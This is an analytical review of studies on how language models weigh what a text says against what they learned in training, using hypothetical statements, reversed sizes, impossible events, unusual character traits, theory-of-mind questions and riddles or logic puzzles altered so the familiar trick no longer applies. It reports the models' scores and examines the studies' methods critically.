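Replacing "cats" with "pets" did not remove the prior. In the baseline, with no first sentence, GPT-3 still favoured "fish" in 73.8% of items. Telling it that the pets were not vegetarians should have left that figure unchanged or raised it. Instead the figure fell by 26 points, presumably because the word "vegetarians" affected the model more than the "not" did.

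GPT-3 did better on the hand-made sentences, at 62.5% after "if" and 33.3% after "because". Li and colleagues suggest this is because those sentences contain words that support both answers. In one, Helen would be in credit if she had received her student loan, and the question is whether she is "worried" or "happy" about her bank balance. Loans and balances are associated with both feelings, so the associations may cancel out and leave the model to rely on the grammar.

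They tested this explanation by adding a word associated with the other answer. In a set of sentences chosen because GPT-3 had no strong preference without context, it favoured "fish" in 34.8% of items after "if the pet had loved vegetables" and in 27.3% after the "because" version. They then changed "vegetables" to "vegetables rather than meat". This keeps nearly the same meaning and makes fish an even worse choice in the "because" version, but the figures rose to 48.5% and 47%. The mention of meat made "fish" more likely in both versions and nearly eliminated the difference between them.

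When the researchers moved the word "meat" to the start of the sentence, as in "if instead of meat, the pet had loved vegetables", the figures were 28.5% and 33.8%, which is the wrong way round. GPT-3 responded sensibly to some grammatical changes. Its preference for "fish" dropped to 14% when "people feed the pet" was changed to "people would feed the pet", which keeps the text in the imagined world. Li and colleagues leave open whether GPT-3 understood hypotheticals or had learned from text how words like "if" and "because" change the associations between other words.

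### Whether a stronger prior helps

Li and colleagues report that, surprisingly, models overrode stronger priors more successfully. GPT-3 had the strongest preference for "fish" without context and for "cabbages" in the imagined world. The researchers suggest that facts that appear often in training data may also appear more often in hypothetical passages, which would give the model more training in overriding them.

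The comparison between models is weak evidence for this, because GPT-3 was also far larger than the others and the other four show no such pattern. GPT-2 had the next strongest prior but was second worst at choosing "cabbages" in the imagined world.

The main evidence is a correlation across items. For each item, the researchers subtracted the log-probability of "fish" from that of "cabbages", once without context and once in the imagined world. The two differences were strongly correlated in every model, with coefficients from 0.61 to 0.91.

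Taken literally, though, a positive correlation between these two numbers would mean the opposite of what the paper concludes. Suppose the hypothetical sentence multiplies the odds of "cabbages" by 20 in every item. A model that had favoured "fish" by 100 to 1 in one item would still favour it by 5 to 1, but if it had favoured "fish" by only 2 to 1 in another, it would now favour "cabbages" by 10 to 1. The two differences would be perfectly correlated, but the model would have overridden only the weaker prior. The paper's conclusion follows only if the researchers reversed the sign of one of the differences, and their description does not mention doing so. Until someone settles this, the finding is not reliable evidence that strong priors help.

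### Which object is bigger

*Probing Physical Reasoning with Counter-Commonsense Context* (Kondo, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2023) uses a task in which association with a context word helps less. The contexts imply that one object is larger than another, as in "A key box contains a monitor", and the question is which is bigger in this situation. The context names both objects, so being mentioned favors neither. To answer correctly, a model has to work out which object is inside the other.

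They built 1,112 examples from 139 templates. Each template uses a verb phrase that implies a size relation, such as "contains", "fills" or "is covered by", and a program inserts suitable nouns. Some contexts agree with the usual sizes ("A key box contains a key") and others reverse them. The table gives accuracy in percent for some models. It also splits the reversed contexts by whether they contain "in" or "into", which give a direct clue about size.

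| | No context | Ordinary | Reversed | Reversed, with "in" or "into" | Reversed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 79.1 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 82.9 | 76.9 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 76.4 | 85.6 | 41.5 | 56.7 | 29.6 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 70.1 | 72.0 | 34.6 | 35.3 | 34.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 63.9 | 69.2 | 41.3 | 46.7 | 36.9 |
| T0++ | 58.9 | 68.2 | 53.0 | 59.3 | 48.0 |
| BERT-large | 49.4 | 50.0 | 52.1 | 48.0 | 55.3 |

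GPT-3 beat the human workers on ordinary contexts but fell to 41.5% on reversed ones, while the humans stayed at about 80%. With two possible answers, a score well below 50% means a model is systematically choosing the wrong one, which here is the object that is usually bigger.

The no-context baseline gives a rough idea of how much the models used the text. GPT-3 was 76.4% accurate without context, so if it had relied only on usual sizes, it would have scored about 23.6% on reversed contexts. This estimate assumes that the pairs of objects are equally difficult in both kinds of context, which may not be quite true. GPT-3 actually scored 41.5%, which suggests that it used the context to some extent. Without "in" or "into", however, it scored 29.6%, not much better than that estimate. ALBERT-xxlarge, a Google model from 2019, scored 34.6% on reversed contexts, compared with about 30% if it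 had not used the text, and the prepositions hardly helped it.

The benefit from "in" may itself come from word matching. A thing that is in another thing is nearly always the smaller of the two, so a model could learn to connect the word directly with the answer. With verbs such as "fills" and "covers", the answer depends more on what happens to the objects. GPT-3 did much better with the prepositions, which suggests that it relied more on an easy clue than on a representation of a monitor inside a key box.

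BERT-large scored 50% on ordinary contexts and 49.4% with no context, so there is no sign that it had learned the usual sizes. Its 52.1% on the reversed contexts, though higher than GPT-3's score, is therefore not evidence that it was better at overriding its prior. As with Flan-T5-base on the paired stories, a small gap between two low scores means little. The smallest ALBERT model has the same scores as BERT-large in every column, which would be unlikely if their answers depended on the question. Identical scores would be expected if both models gave the same answer every time, for example that the first object is larger.

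Kondo and colleagues suggest that BERT's weaker common sense may have interfered less with judging the context, but BERT's scores provide no evidence that it judged the context at all.

### Possible events and related words

The parking ticket from "the brake", an impossible event whose words go together, belongs to a set of sentences in which Michaelov and colleagues varied separately whether an event was possible, whether it was typical, and whether the key word was related to the rest of the sentence. In another example, the cure for a disease was discovered by one of five things:

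- **The doctor** is possible, typical and related to the topic.
- **The patient** is possible and related, but not typical.
- **The guest** is possible, but neither typical nor related.
- **The medication** is impossible but related.
- **The stamp** is impossible and unrelated.

There were 154 pairs of English sentences for each comparison, and a model was right if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability. The models were base models, meaning that they had learned to predict text but had no further training to follow instructions. The percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, show the effect of each change:

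| Possible word | Against "the medication" | Against "the stamp" |
|---|---|---|
| "the doctor" | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| "the patient" | 79.4 | 97.4 |
| "the guest" | 31.0 | 79.4 |

The model's almost perfect result in the top row doesn't show whether it knows what can discover a cure, because a doctor is also the typical discoverer and fits the topic. The model chose the possible event in 79.4% of pairs when both words were related to the topic or neither was, and in 31% when only the impossible word was related.

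Scores on that hardest comparison ranged from 16.8% for Gemma 2 9B to 42.6% for a 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM. (The paper's text gives the number of models as 35, but its score table lists 40.) The pattern was similar in Mandarin, where scores ranged from 22.4% to 50%, though each comparison had only 57 pairs. In a statistical analysis of the English results, relatedness still mattered after controlling for how typical the events were and how common the words were.

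These results concern the probability of a sentence, which depends on much besides whether the event is possible. A model might represent that medication can't discover anything and still give the sentence a high probability because the words go together. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked inside the models for information about whether an event is possible. They used a simple *probe*, a classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

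The researchers used matched pairs of sentences, such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh". For each pair, they took the model's activations at the final full stop of each sentence and subtracted one set from the other. They averaged these differences over many pairs to get a direction that separates, for example, unlikely events from nonsensical ones. They could then check which of two new sentences lay further along that direction.

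In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method reliably picked out the possible event even in the pairs with misleading words, such as research funded by "the traveler" or "the microscope". Sentence probabilities were systematically wrong on the same pairs. Results for smaller models were mixed. The directions also matched people's judgments more closely than sentence probabilities did. For example, Gemma 2 9B had the lowest score on Michaelov and colleagues' hardest comparison, but a statistical model using its directions estimated a 9% chance that people would call cleaning a cloud possible, compared with 57% using its sentence probabilities. In fact, 5% of people called it possible.

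Comparing word probabilities, as in the cats test, may therefore underestimate how much a model represents about a situation. However, information that researchers can read from a model's activations does not necessarily affect what it writes. Lepori and colleagues found some early evidence that this information does. They added the direction for impossible events to the activations of Gemma 2 2B while it continued the sentence "Someone fed the child with a". Its most likely continuations, which had included "spoon" and "bottle of milk", then included "new song" and "video game".

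## Characters whose traits and wishes depart from the norm

John's dislike of hot soup appears only in the story about him, so a model cannot have learned it in training. It has to take the trait from one sentence and apply it to later events. The preferences category of the paired stories tested this directly, but only on models from 2022 and earlier. Later studies have examined how newer models handle a character's traits, wishes and personal rules, but few set a trait against a common assumption as cleanly as the soup story does.

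### The vegetarian and the cheeseburger

One way to test whether a model has kept track of a character's trait is to have the character act against it. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel et al., 2026) does this by giving four open models pairs of short stories. In one version, Mary is a health nut who has been a strict vegetarian for ten years. In the other, she has never worried about her diet. In the rest of the story, which is the same in both versions, Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries. Many people order cheeseburgers, so a model that had lost track of the trait should treat the two orders the same way.

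Psychologists wrote 18 of the pairs for research on how people read, and most of those go back to a 1993 study by Albrecht and O'Brien. De Langis and colleagues wrote the other seven with help from Anthropic's model Claude and revised them after feedback from psychologists. In 15 of the 25 pairs, a character acts contrary to a trait, as Mary does. In the other ten, an event clashes with the setting. For example, a family on holiday in the desert gets caught in a rainstorm, or a man wears old faded jeans to a formal restaurant.

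The first measure is how much the critical sentence surprises the model, expressed as *perplexity*. If a sentence has n tokens and the model gave them the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 6 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among six equally likely tokens. Because perplexity is an average per token, doubling it for an eight-token sentence makes the whole sentence 2⁸, or 256, times less probable.

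For the second measure, the researchers trained probes to tell from a model's activations which version it had read, once at the end of the critical sentence and once at the end of the story. For the third, they asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variations of the prompt. The first three columns below show how accurately each method separated the two versions, in percent, where guessing would give 50. The last two show the average ratings.

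| | Perplexity | Probe at the critical sentence | Probe at the end | Rating, coherent version | Rating, incoherent version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0 | 94.2 | 81.7 | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0 | 85.0 | 66.7 | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.0 | 95.8 | 81.7 | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.9 | 80.0 | 68.3 | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning mode | 77.2 | 84.2 | 62.5 | 6.17 | 5.00 |
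| R1-Distill-Llama 8B, reasoning mode | 84.5 | 85.0 | 60.0 | 6.17 | 5.97 |

The first four models date from 2024 and the two reasoning models from 2025. All six gave the critical sentence a higher perplexity, on average, in the incoherent version, so what they had read about the character affected their predictions. It is less clear how much of this is due to Mary's vegetarianism. In the coherent version, Mary sees no reason to eat nutritious food, which makes a cheeseburger more likely than usual. Measuring the effect of the vegetarianism alone would require a third version that gives no information about her diet.

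By the end of the story, the probes were much less accurate, especially in the smaller models. De Langis and colleagues mention that the models may have lost the information as they read on, or may have left it at earlier tokens. A model of this kind can draw on its activations at earlier tokens when it processes a new one, so it doesn't need to copy everything forward to the last token. A probe that reads only the last token would miss anything that wasn't copied.

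The ratings show the weakest reaction. Llama 3.1 70B separated the two versions best, by 1.66 points according to the paper, and four of the six models separated them by less than one point. (The paper's differences don't always match its averages. The averages differ by 1.86 points for Llama 3.1 70B and by 0.23 for Llama 3.1 8B, for which the paper prints 0.00.) Asking the models a true-or-false question about whether the story was coherent did not help.

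The paper reports no ratings by people, so it is hard to say how large the difference in ratings should be. One odd sentence in an otherwise orderly story might lower the rating by only a point or two, and a reader could also suppose that Mary had stopped being a vegetarian. The prompts may have made the difference less clear, since one of the three basic wordings had the model rate the story's "quality" on a scale from poor to high coherence. Still, some difference would be reasonable, and Qwen2.5 7B's ratings showed almost none.

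De Langis and colleagues conclude that reasoning mode does not substantially improve the ratings. The Llama results fit this conclusion, since the model trained to reason did no better than the ordinary one of the same size. The Qwen results fit it less well, because ratings of the versions differed by 1.17 points with Qwen3 8B and by only 0.02 with Qwen2.5 7B. However, those two models differ in much besides reasoning, so the comparison can't show what caused the improvement. The written reasoning did contain false alarms, such as Qwen3 8B's comment that it was "a bit odd" for a character to exercise before and after his walks.

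### Broken traits and broken settings

De Langis and colleagues also report that models react more strongly to events that contradict a story's setting than to events that contradict a character's traits. They suggest that this is because the dryness of deserts, for example, is covered in training, whereas a character's traits appear only in the story. If so, models would probably also handle John's taste in soup poorly, since it too appears only in the story.

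The perplexity results support this less than they seem to. In Llama 3.1 70B, average perplexity on the original 18 pairs rose from 6.3 to 11.7 when a character broke a trait, and from 16.0 to 31.3 when an event broke the setting. Perplexity roughly doubled in both cases, though the second increase is almost three times as large in absolute terms because it starts from a much higher level. The ratio is the better measure because it shows how many times less probable the sentence's tokens became on average, whatever the starting level. By that measure, broken settings had the larger effect in four of the six models, while broken traits had the larger effect in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 72B. In Qwen2.5 72B, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.2 for traits and 1.9 for settings.

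The probes were generally more accurate for settings too, which is better evidence for the difference. But the researchers trained separate probes on the 15 trait pairs and the 10 setting pairs, and with so few stories, a handful of unusually clear ones could produce the result.

The paper contrasts the models with human readers, who showed no such difference. In data that Rizzella and O'Brien published in 2024, people spent an average of 1,968 milliseconds on the critical sentence in the setting stories and 1,914 in the trait stories, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .523). However, these averages combine the coherent and incoherent versions. A comparison that matched the models' results would measure how much longer people take to read the cheeseburger sentence when Mary is a vegetarian than when she is not, and test whether such delays are longer for settings than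 for traits. De Langis and colleagues had too little human data to test this, so it is still unknown whether people and models differ here.

### When the cheeseburger makes sense

A vegetarian's cheeseburger is both surprising and contradictory, and a probe might detect either. To separate the two, de Langis and colleagues used a third version of the stories, from an earlier reading study. This version still describes Mary as a vegetarian but adds that the description was a mistake. Her friend Joan had overheard people at a party talking about a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. The cheeseburger no longer contradicts anything, though someone who has just read about vegetarians and health food might still not expect it.

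De Langis and colleagues trained new probes for each pair of versions. In Llama 3.1 70B, the probes distinguished the incoherent version from the ordinary coherent one with 92% accuracy, but from the explained one with only 64% accuracy. In the other five models, accuracy on the second comparison was between 41% and 62%. The researchers take this as a sign that the models represent how unexpected an event is more than whether it contradicts the story.

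A third comparison in the same table complicates that reading. If the probes detected surprise, and the explained cheeseburger were still surprising, they should easily tell the explained version from the coherent one. Yet they scored only 54% in Llama 3.1 70B and between 43% and 53% in the other models. The probes therefore had trouble telling the explained version from either of the other two versions. Perhaps the added passage removes the surprise in some stories but not others. The perplexity of the critical sentence in the explained version would help to settle this, but the paper does not report it.

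The scores are also unreliable. Each is the best result from any layer of the model, which should push it above 50% even if there is nothing to find, so a score of 41% suggests a lot of noise. Earlier reading studies, which de Langis and colleagues cite, also found that people still have some difficulty with the sentence after reading a passage that explains it, though less than without the passage.

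None of these measures involves a question about Mary. A model might correctly answer that a strict vegetarian won't want a cheeseburger, and still give the story a 6 for coherence when she orders one. Noticing that a character has acted against a trait is a different task from using the trait to answer a question, so the models' weak ratings don't show that they would answer incorrectly about John's soup. The study also includes no proprietary models, because it required access to activations.

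### Unusual wishes and emotions

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others think, want and feel. Some questions in tests of this ability come in pairs, like the soup stories, where the usual answer is right in one version and wrong in the other.

The closest match is in *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of questions used to test ten models from 2023 in Chinese and English. In one question, Xiao Ming receives a bicycle for his birthday, and the model has to choose how he feels. The correct answer is "happy". In the matching question, he had hoped for a computer or a new game, and the correct answer is "disappointed". The collection includes 100 questions about typical emotions, like the first, and 100 about atypical ones, like the second. The table gives some of the models' accuracy in percent on the English version. The human participants took the Chinese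 version.

| | Typical emotion | Atypical emotion | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93 | 94 | −1 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 94 | 55 | 39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 86 | 56 | 30 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 89 | 50 | 39 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 83 | 30 | 53 |

GPT-4 did as well as people when the character felt what most people would feel, but far worse than people when the character felt something else. Its gap was slightly smaller in Chinese than in English, at 33 points. Its English score on the atypical questions stayed at 55% when it was asked to reason step by step.

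Part of this gap may come from the answer options, which are embarrassed, happy, disappointed and regretful. Only one of these is pleasant, so a model can answer the typical question correctly just by recognising that a birthday present is good news. For the atypical question, it has to choose among three unpleasant emotions. A model that answered "regretful" would have correctly inferred that Xiao Ming was unhappy but would still be marked wrong. The paper does not report how many of the wrong answers were the usual emotion, which we would need to know to attribute the errors to the prior.

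ToMBench also has a category called discrepant desires. In the published example, a keen hiker invites a quiet librarian to spend the weekend with him, and the question is where he plans to take her. Their tastes differ, but neither is unusual, so the example is not as close to John's case as the category's name suggests. The category has only 20 questions, and people got 70% of them right, so GPT-4's score of 45% in English is weak evidence about priors.

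*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and larger collection, tested on 22 models released between 2023 and late 2025, including GPT-5.1. But it lacks the most useful feature of the older one. In its questions on atypical emotions, the character has already shown the emotion and the model has to explain it. For example, Xiaomei wins a singing competition but lowers her head and looks uncomfortable, and the right explanation is that she worries about a friend's jealousy. A model that expects winners to be happy can't make that mistake here, because "happy" is not among the answers.

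In another task, twins disagree about their birthday meal. Luna wants hotpot and Lluvia wants steamed fish, and the questions are about what each would choose and how each would feel at a given restaurant. A model has to keep track of who wants what, but no common assumption favours hotpot over fish. For both tasks, the paper's text gives only a general range for the scores on emotions and desires, most of which lie between 80% and 95%.

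The CogToM task that comes closest to featuring an unusual taste adapts a well-known experiment with toddlers. Ayaka tastes carrots, broccoli and a cookie, and is delighted only by the broccoli. She then asks for more. The model, addressed as "you", is told that it loves cookies and dislikes broccoli and carrots, and has to choose which food to hand her. The two human annotators agreed on every question of this type. The models averaged about 60%, compared with about 95% on another task about desires, in which a character's plan is interrupted and the model has to remember the plan.

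Some older models did much worse than the 25% expected from guessing, with Llama 2 7B scoring below 20%. The researchers asked each question five times with the options in different positions, so a habit of picking, say, the first option can't explain this. The model must have tended to choose a particular wrong food. In Ayaka's case that would presumably be the cookie, which the model could have chosen because most people prefer cookies to broccoli or because the "you" in the question does. Telling these explanations apart would require a version in which "you" love broccoli and Ayaka loves cookies. The 60% is an average over models released more than two years apart, so we can't infer from it how the newest ones did.

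A model may also misapply a character's stated wish when the wish is ordinary. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, gave a May 2024 version of GPT-4o simple situations in which a character likes or dislikes apples and oranges. One container of fruit is next to him and another is across the room, and the model had to predict which he would open. Its predictions best matched a set of rules that accounted for his likes, his beliefs and the effort of walking. The researchers then kept the logic the same but replaced the fruit with action and romance films, and the distance with waiting time. The model's predictions in the two tasks correlated only moderately (r = .48). So when a model gets an unusual taste wrong, it may be applying stated tastes unreliably, whether or not they are unusual. Ruling this out requires a matched story in which the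 character has a common taste.

### Personal rules

Some characters have arbitrary rules. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) used such rules to test memory systems, which save notes from a user's conversations and give them to a model later. In one example, Marek gives his carved wooden coin only to people who have been his friends for at least seven years. GPT-5-mini, the model that answered the questions, hedged in a few cases even though the notes contained the information it needed. When a user who had known Marek for eight years asked whether he would get the coin, the model answered, "Probably — but not guaranteed."

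The official answer is yes, but the hedge is defensible. The word "only" makes seven years of friendship a requirement but doesn't guarantee a coin to everyone who meets it. The note GPT-5-mini received was also weaker than the original rule. It described Marek as "usually ready" to give the coin away after seven years.

The model made a clearer mistake about Nacho, a small dog that performs a four-minute barking routine at passersby, but only from the upstairs balcony. Given a scene in which a delivery person is at the gate while Nacho sits downstairs, the model answered that he would probably start the routine, perhaps after trotting upstairs. A prior may have contributed to this error, since dogs commonly bark at delivery people, whereas no comparable prior conflicts with the rule about Marek's coin. But the test doesn't isolate the prior's effect, because it has no matched version in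 which a dog behaves as dogs usually do. Garg and colleagues also report that such errors were rare.

Far more often, the memory system had damaged the rule before the model saw it. One character builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The saved notes mentioned the automatons and a chart of his motivation but not the threshold. An assistant that relies on saved notes can also lose a person's unusual habit this way, and a better model could not recover it from the notes.

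### A preference against a cultural norm

The question in the soup story is about what John likes, so his taste is enough to answer it. When a question is about what someone should do, a personal preference may conflict with what other people expect. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) presents a large set of such conflicts. In one, a guest at a meal in India would like to start while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. The model has to choose between following the custom and allowing the preference.

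The six models differed widely in how often they allowed the preference. Llama 3.1 8B did so most often, followed by GPT-5.4-mini, while a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral almost always chose the custom. Most models allowed the preference more often when the other person involved also preferred to ignore the custom, but Mistral did not. Models set a custom aside more often for reasons of taste, identity, health or safety than for habit or convenience.

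These results show which option a model tends to choose, but not that a prior overrode the text. The custom is one of the two options in the prompt, so a model can choose it without having learned anything about Indian dining. There is also no right answer to measure errors against. Borah and colleagues asked people in five countries to judge the situations, and respondents agreed with one another least about the customs of their own country. A model that always chooses the custom is rigid, but it has not misread the text, as a model does when it predicts that John will enjoy hot soup.

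## Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

A model's prior can also come from a single text. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The explanation is that his horse is named Sunday. If someone changes the last "Sunday" to "Monday", the story needs no explanation. A model that still gives a trick answer is answering the original riddle from its training data.

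The expectation that people like soup hot comes from many texts about different people and usually helps with texts about new people, whereas the expectation about the cowboy comes from copies of a single text and helps only with that text. Common sense gives the wrong answer about John's soup but the right answer about a cowboy who leaves on Monday. A model that gets the cowboy wrong has therefore given more weight to a remembered text than to either common sense or the words of the question. In both tests, a few words determine the right answer, while what the model has learned from similar texts favours another.

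Researchers can measure this kind of prior by asking the model the original riddle, or by giving it the riddle's first words and seeing whether it can finish the text. Removing the context doesn't work, because the riddle's own wording prompts the remembered answer. A famous quotation with a changed ending also conflicts with remembered text, whereas a longer problem with a false premise about the world conflicts with general knowledge.

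### Riddles with the trick removed

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, three girls share an umbrella and none of them gets wet, because it isn't raining. In the altered version, they have three umbrellas on a rainy walk. Another original is about something that has keys but can't open locks (a piano), which the altered version changes to something that has keys and can open locks.

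The researchers asked nine models all 60 riddles, ten times each, and requested one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers and agreed closely with a person who scored 240 of them. The researchers also gave 100 adults three riddles of each kind. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column shows the share of the original riddles that each model could complete almost word for word when given the beginning.

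| | Original | Altered | Drop in points | Completed from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 63.1 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 10.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 47.3 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 43.2 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 42.7 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 38.7 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 17.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 22.8 | 3 |
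| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 23.0 | 10 |
| All models | 84.9 | 50.7 | 34.2 | |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | −30.0 | |

People found the altered riddles much easier than the originals, but every model did worse on them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the originals and the lowest on the altered versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score dropped the least.

Most of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles (90.8%) came from treating the riddle as if it still had a trick. People adjusted better to the content, giving non-literal answers to 63.3% of the original riddles but only 11.6% of the altered ones. Their scores on the altered riddles therefore can't be explained by a habit of taking every question literally, although such a habit would also produce good scores there. The models gave non-literal answers to 82.7% of the originals and 49.7% of the altered riddles, a smaller drop.

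The scoring was fairly generous. A model could answer that the horse's name is Sunday and still get credit in the Monday version, because a cowboy could leave on a Monday riding a horse named Sunday. When the researchers accepted only the intended answers, the models' drop was somewhat larger. Some of the altered riddles are odd. One asks whether you can spell "that" without any T's, which still depends on the original's play on the word "that". People missed about a fifth of the altered riddles, so the models' 30-point shortfall against people measures the problem better than their shortfall against a perfect score.

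Fascendini and colleagues state that no model ran in reasoning mode, but they explicitly switched it off only for Qwen3.5. They left the other models on their default settings, so the statement is true of those models only if reasoning was off by default.

### How memory of a riddle affects the answer

Fascendini and colleagues tested how well each model remembered the original riddles by giving it the first 40% of each riddle's words and asking it to continue word for word. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared with the real ending, and counted 0.8 or more as nearly word for word. All nine models could complete the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" (the answer is an echo), but there were others that no model could complete.

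The researchers then tested whether a model's memory of a riddle predicted its accuracy on both versions, allowing for some riddles being harder and some models being better overall. They report an *odds ratio*, the factor by which the odds of a right answer change when the memory score rises by one standard deviation. It was 1.43 for the originals and 0.76 for the altered versions. If a model would otherwise get each version right half the time, then with a memory score one standard deviation higher it would get the original right about 59% of the time and the altered version about 43%.

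This is good evidence that remembered text causes some of the errors. A general habit of looking for tricks in anything that resembles a riddle would not by itself explain why a model does worse on altered versions of the riddles it remembers best.

But a model that has memorized a riddle can still answer the altered version correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed as many riddles from memory as Claude Opus 4.6, yet it scored 86% on the altered versions, while Claude scored 34.6%. The study does not show what caused this difference.

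### Logic puzzles made easy

Two studies from 2025 did the same with logic puzzles and included reasoning models. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) slightly edited 97 well-known puzzles so that each had an obvious answer. They call the edited puzzles "unpuzzles".

One altered puzzle is based on a famous question about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. The original asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The right answer is "a bank teller", because two things together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The altered version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in that movement. The right answer is now that she is active in the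 movement, but OpenAI's o1 still chose "bank teller" and explained the logic of the original question.

Four people checked the models' answers. They also counted how many solutions to altered puzzles wrongly reused assumptions or steps from the original puzzles, an error the researchers call *context corruption*. They left out o3 and DeepSeek R1, which often gave only a final answer.

| | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Altered solutions with carried-over material (of 97) |
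|---|---|---|---|
| o3, reasoning model | 87.6 | 74.2 | not counted |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning model | 93.8 | 62.9 | 34 |
| o1, reasoning model | 86.7 | 59.8 | 38 |
| DeepSeek R1, reasoning model | 87.6 | 59.8 | not counted |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 76 |
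| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | 80 |

In the most extreme cases, which the researchers call "delirium", a model gave almost exactly the original solution and so got the altered puzzle wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this on 20 of the 97 puzzles, o1 on 22 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 40. Reusing parts of the original solution didn't always lead to a wrong answer. In one puzzle, two chameleons of different colours both turn the third colour when they meet, and the question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. The original starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, which makes this impossible. The altered version starts with 15 purple ones, which makes it easy, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. Model o1 correctly answered "yes", but it adapted the original's impossibility proof and never mentioned the simple pairing.

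These scores overstate how often models fail on altered puzzles in general. The puzzle writers had instructions to check that large models still got the new version wrong, and to try another edit if the models got it right. So the set consists largely of edits that some model had already gotten wrong.

Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of the altered puzzles in new settings with the same logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams. If a model fails on the chameleons but succeeds on the fans, the familiar wording is probably the cause. All nine models in this comparison did better on the rewritten versions, with gains from 5 points for o3 (75% to 80%) to 19 for GPT-4o (33% to 52%). However, the researchers had o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash write the new versions and kept only those that the model that wrote them could solve. Some improvement would therefore be expected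 even if wording made no difference, because the altered puzzles were selected partly for being hard for models and the rewritten ones for being easy.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 puzzles. They report nearly perfect accuracy on the originals. On the variants, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Five smaller open models scored between 22.1% (Mistral 7B) and 49.7% (Qwen2.5 7B).

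When a detail of a familiar puzzle changes, the typical error is "phantom recall", in which a model confidently gives a remembered solution that no longer fits. In one puzzle, a condemned man has to choose between a room on fire, a room of gunmen, and a room of lions that haven't eaten in three years. He should choose the lions, which must be dead. The variant changes three years to three days. One model still chose the lions and justified the remembered answer with the false claim that they would be dead or extremely weak after three days.

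Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also classified, step by step, the errors in 50 solutions from the smaller open models. When a step's starting point was faulty, it most often relied on too little evidence or on assumptions that the puzzle didn't support. These categories show where an argument went wrong, but not whether the model was following a remembered solution.

Some of the official answers are tricks. In one variant, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without using the bridge and without getting "a single fur wet". The official answer is that the dog is bald. A model that suggests the river is frozen gets no credit, although that explanation isn't clearly worse.

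### Reasoning mode and newer models

The reasoning models did best in both studies of logic puzzles. On the altered puzzles, o3 beat GPT-4o by about 55 points in one study and 30 in the other. But o3 and GPT-4o are different models, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from reasoning.

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares four models more directly, with reasoning mode off and on. Each model answered 80 simplified puzzles, based on ten familiar ones, 16 times each. The table gives accuracy in percent.

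| | Reasoning mode off | Reasoning mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 |

Reasoning mode made three of the models much worse and made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both settings, so the comparison is between ordinary written steps and the much longer reasoning these models learned in training.

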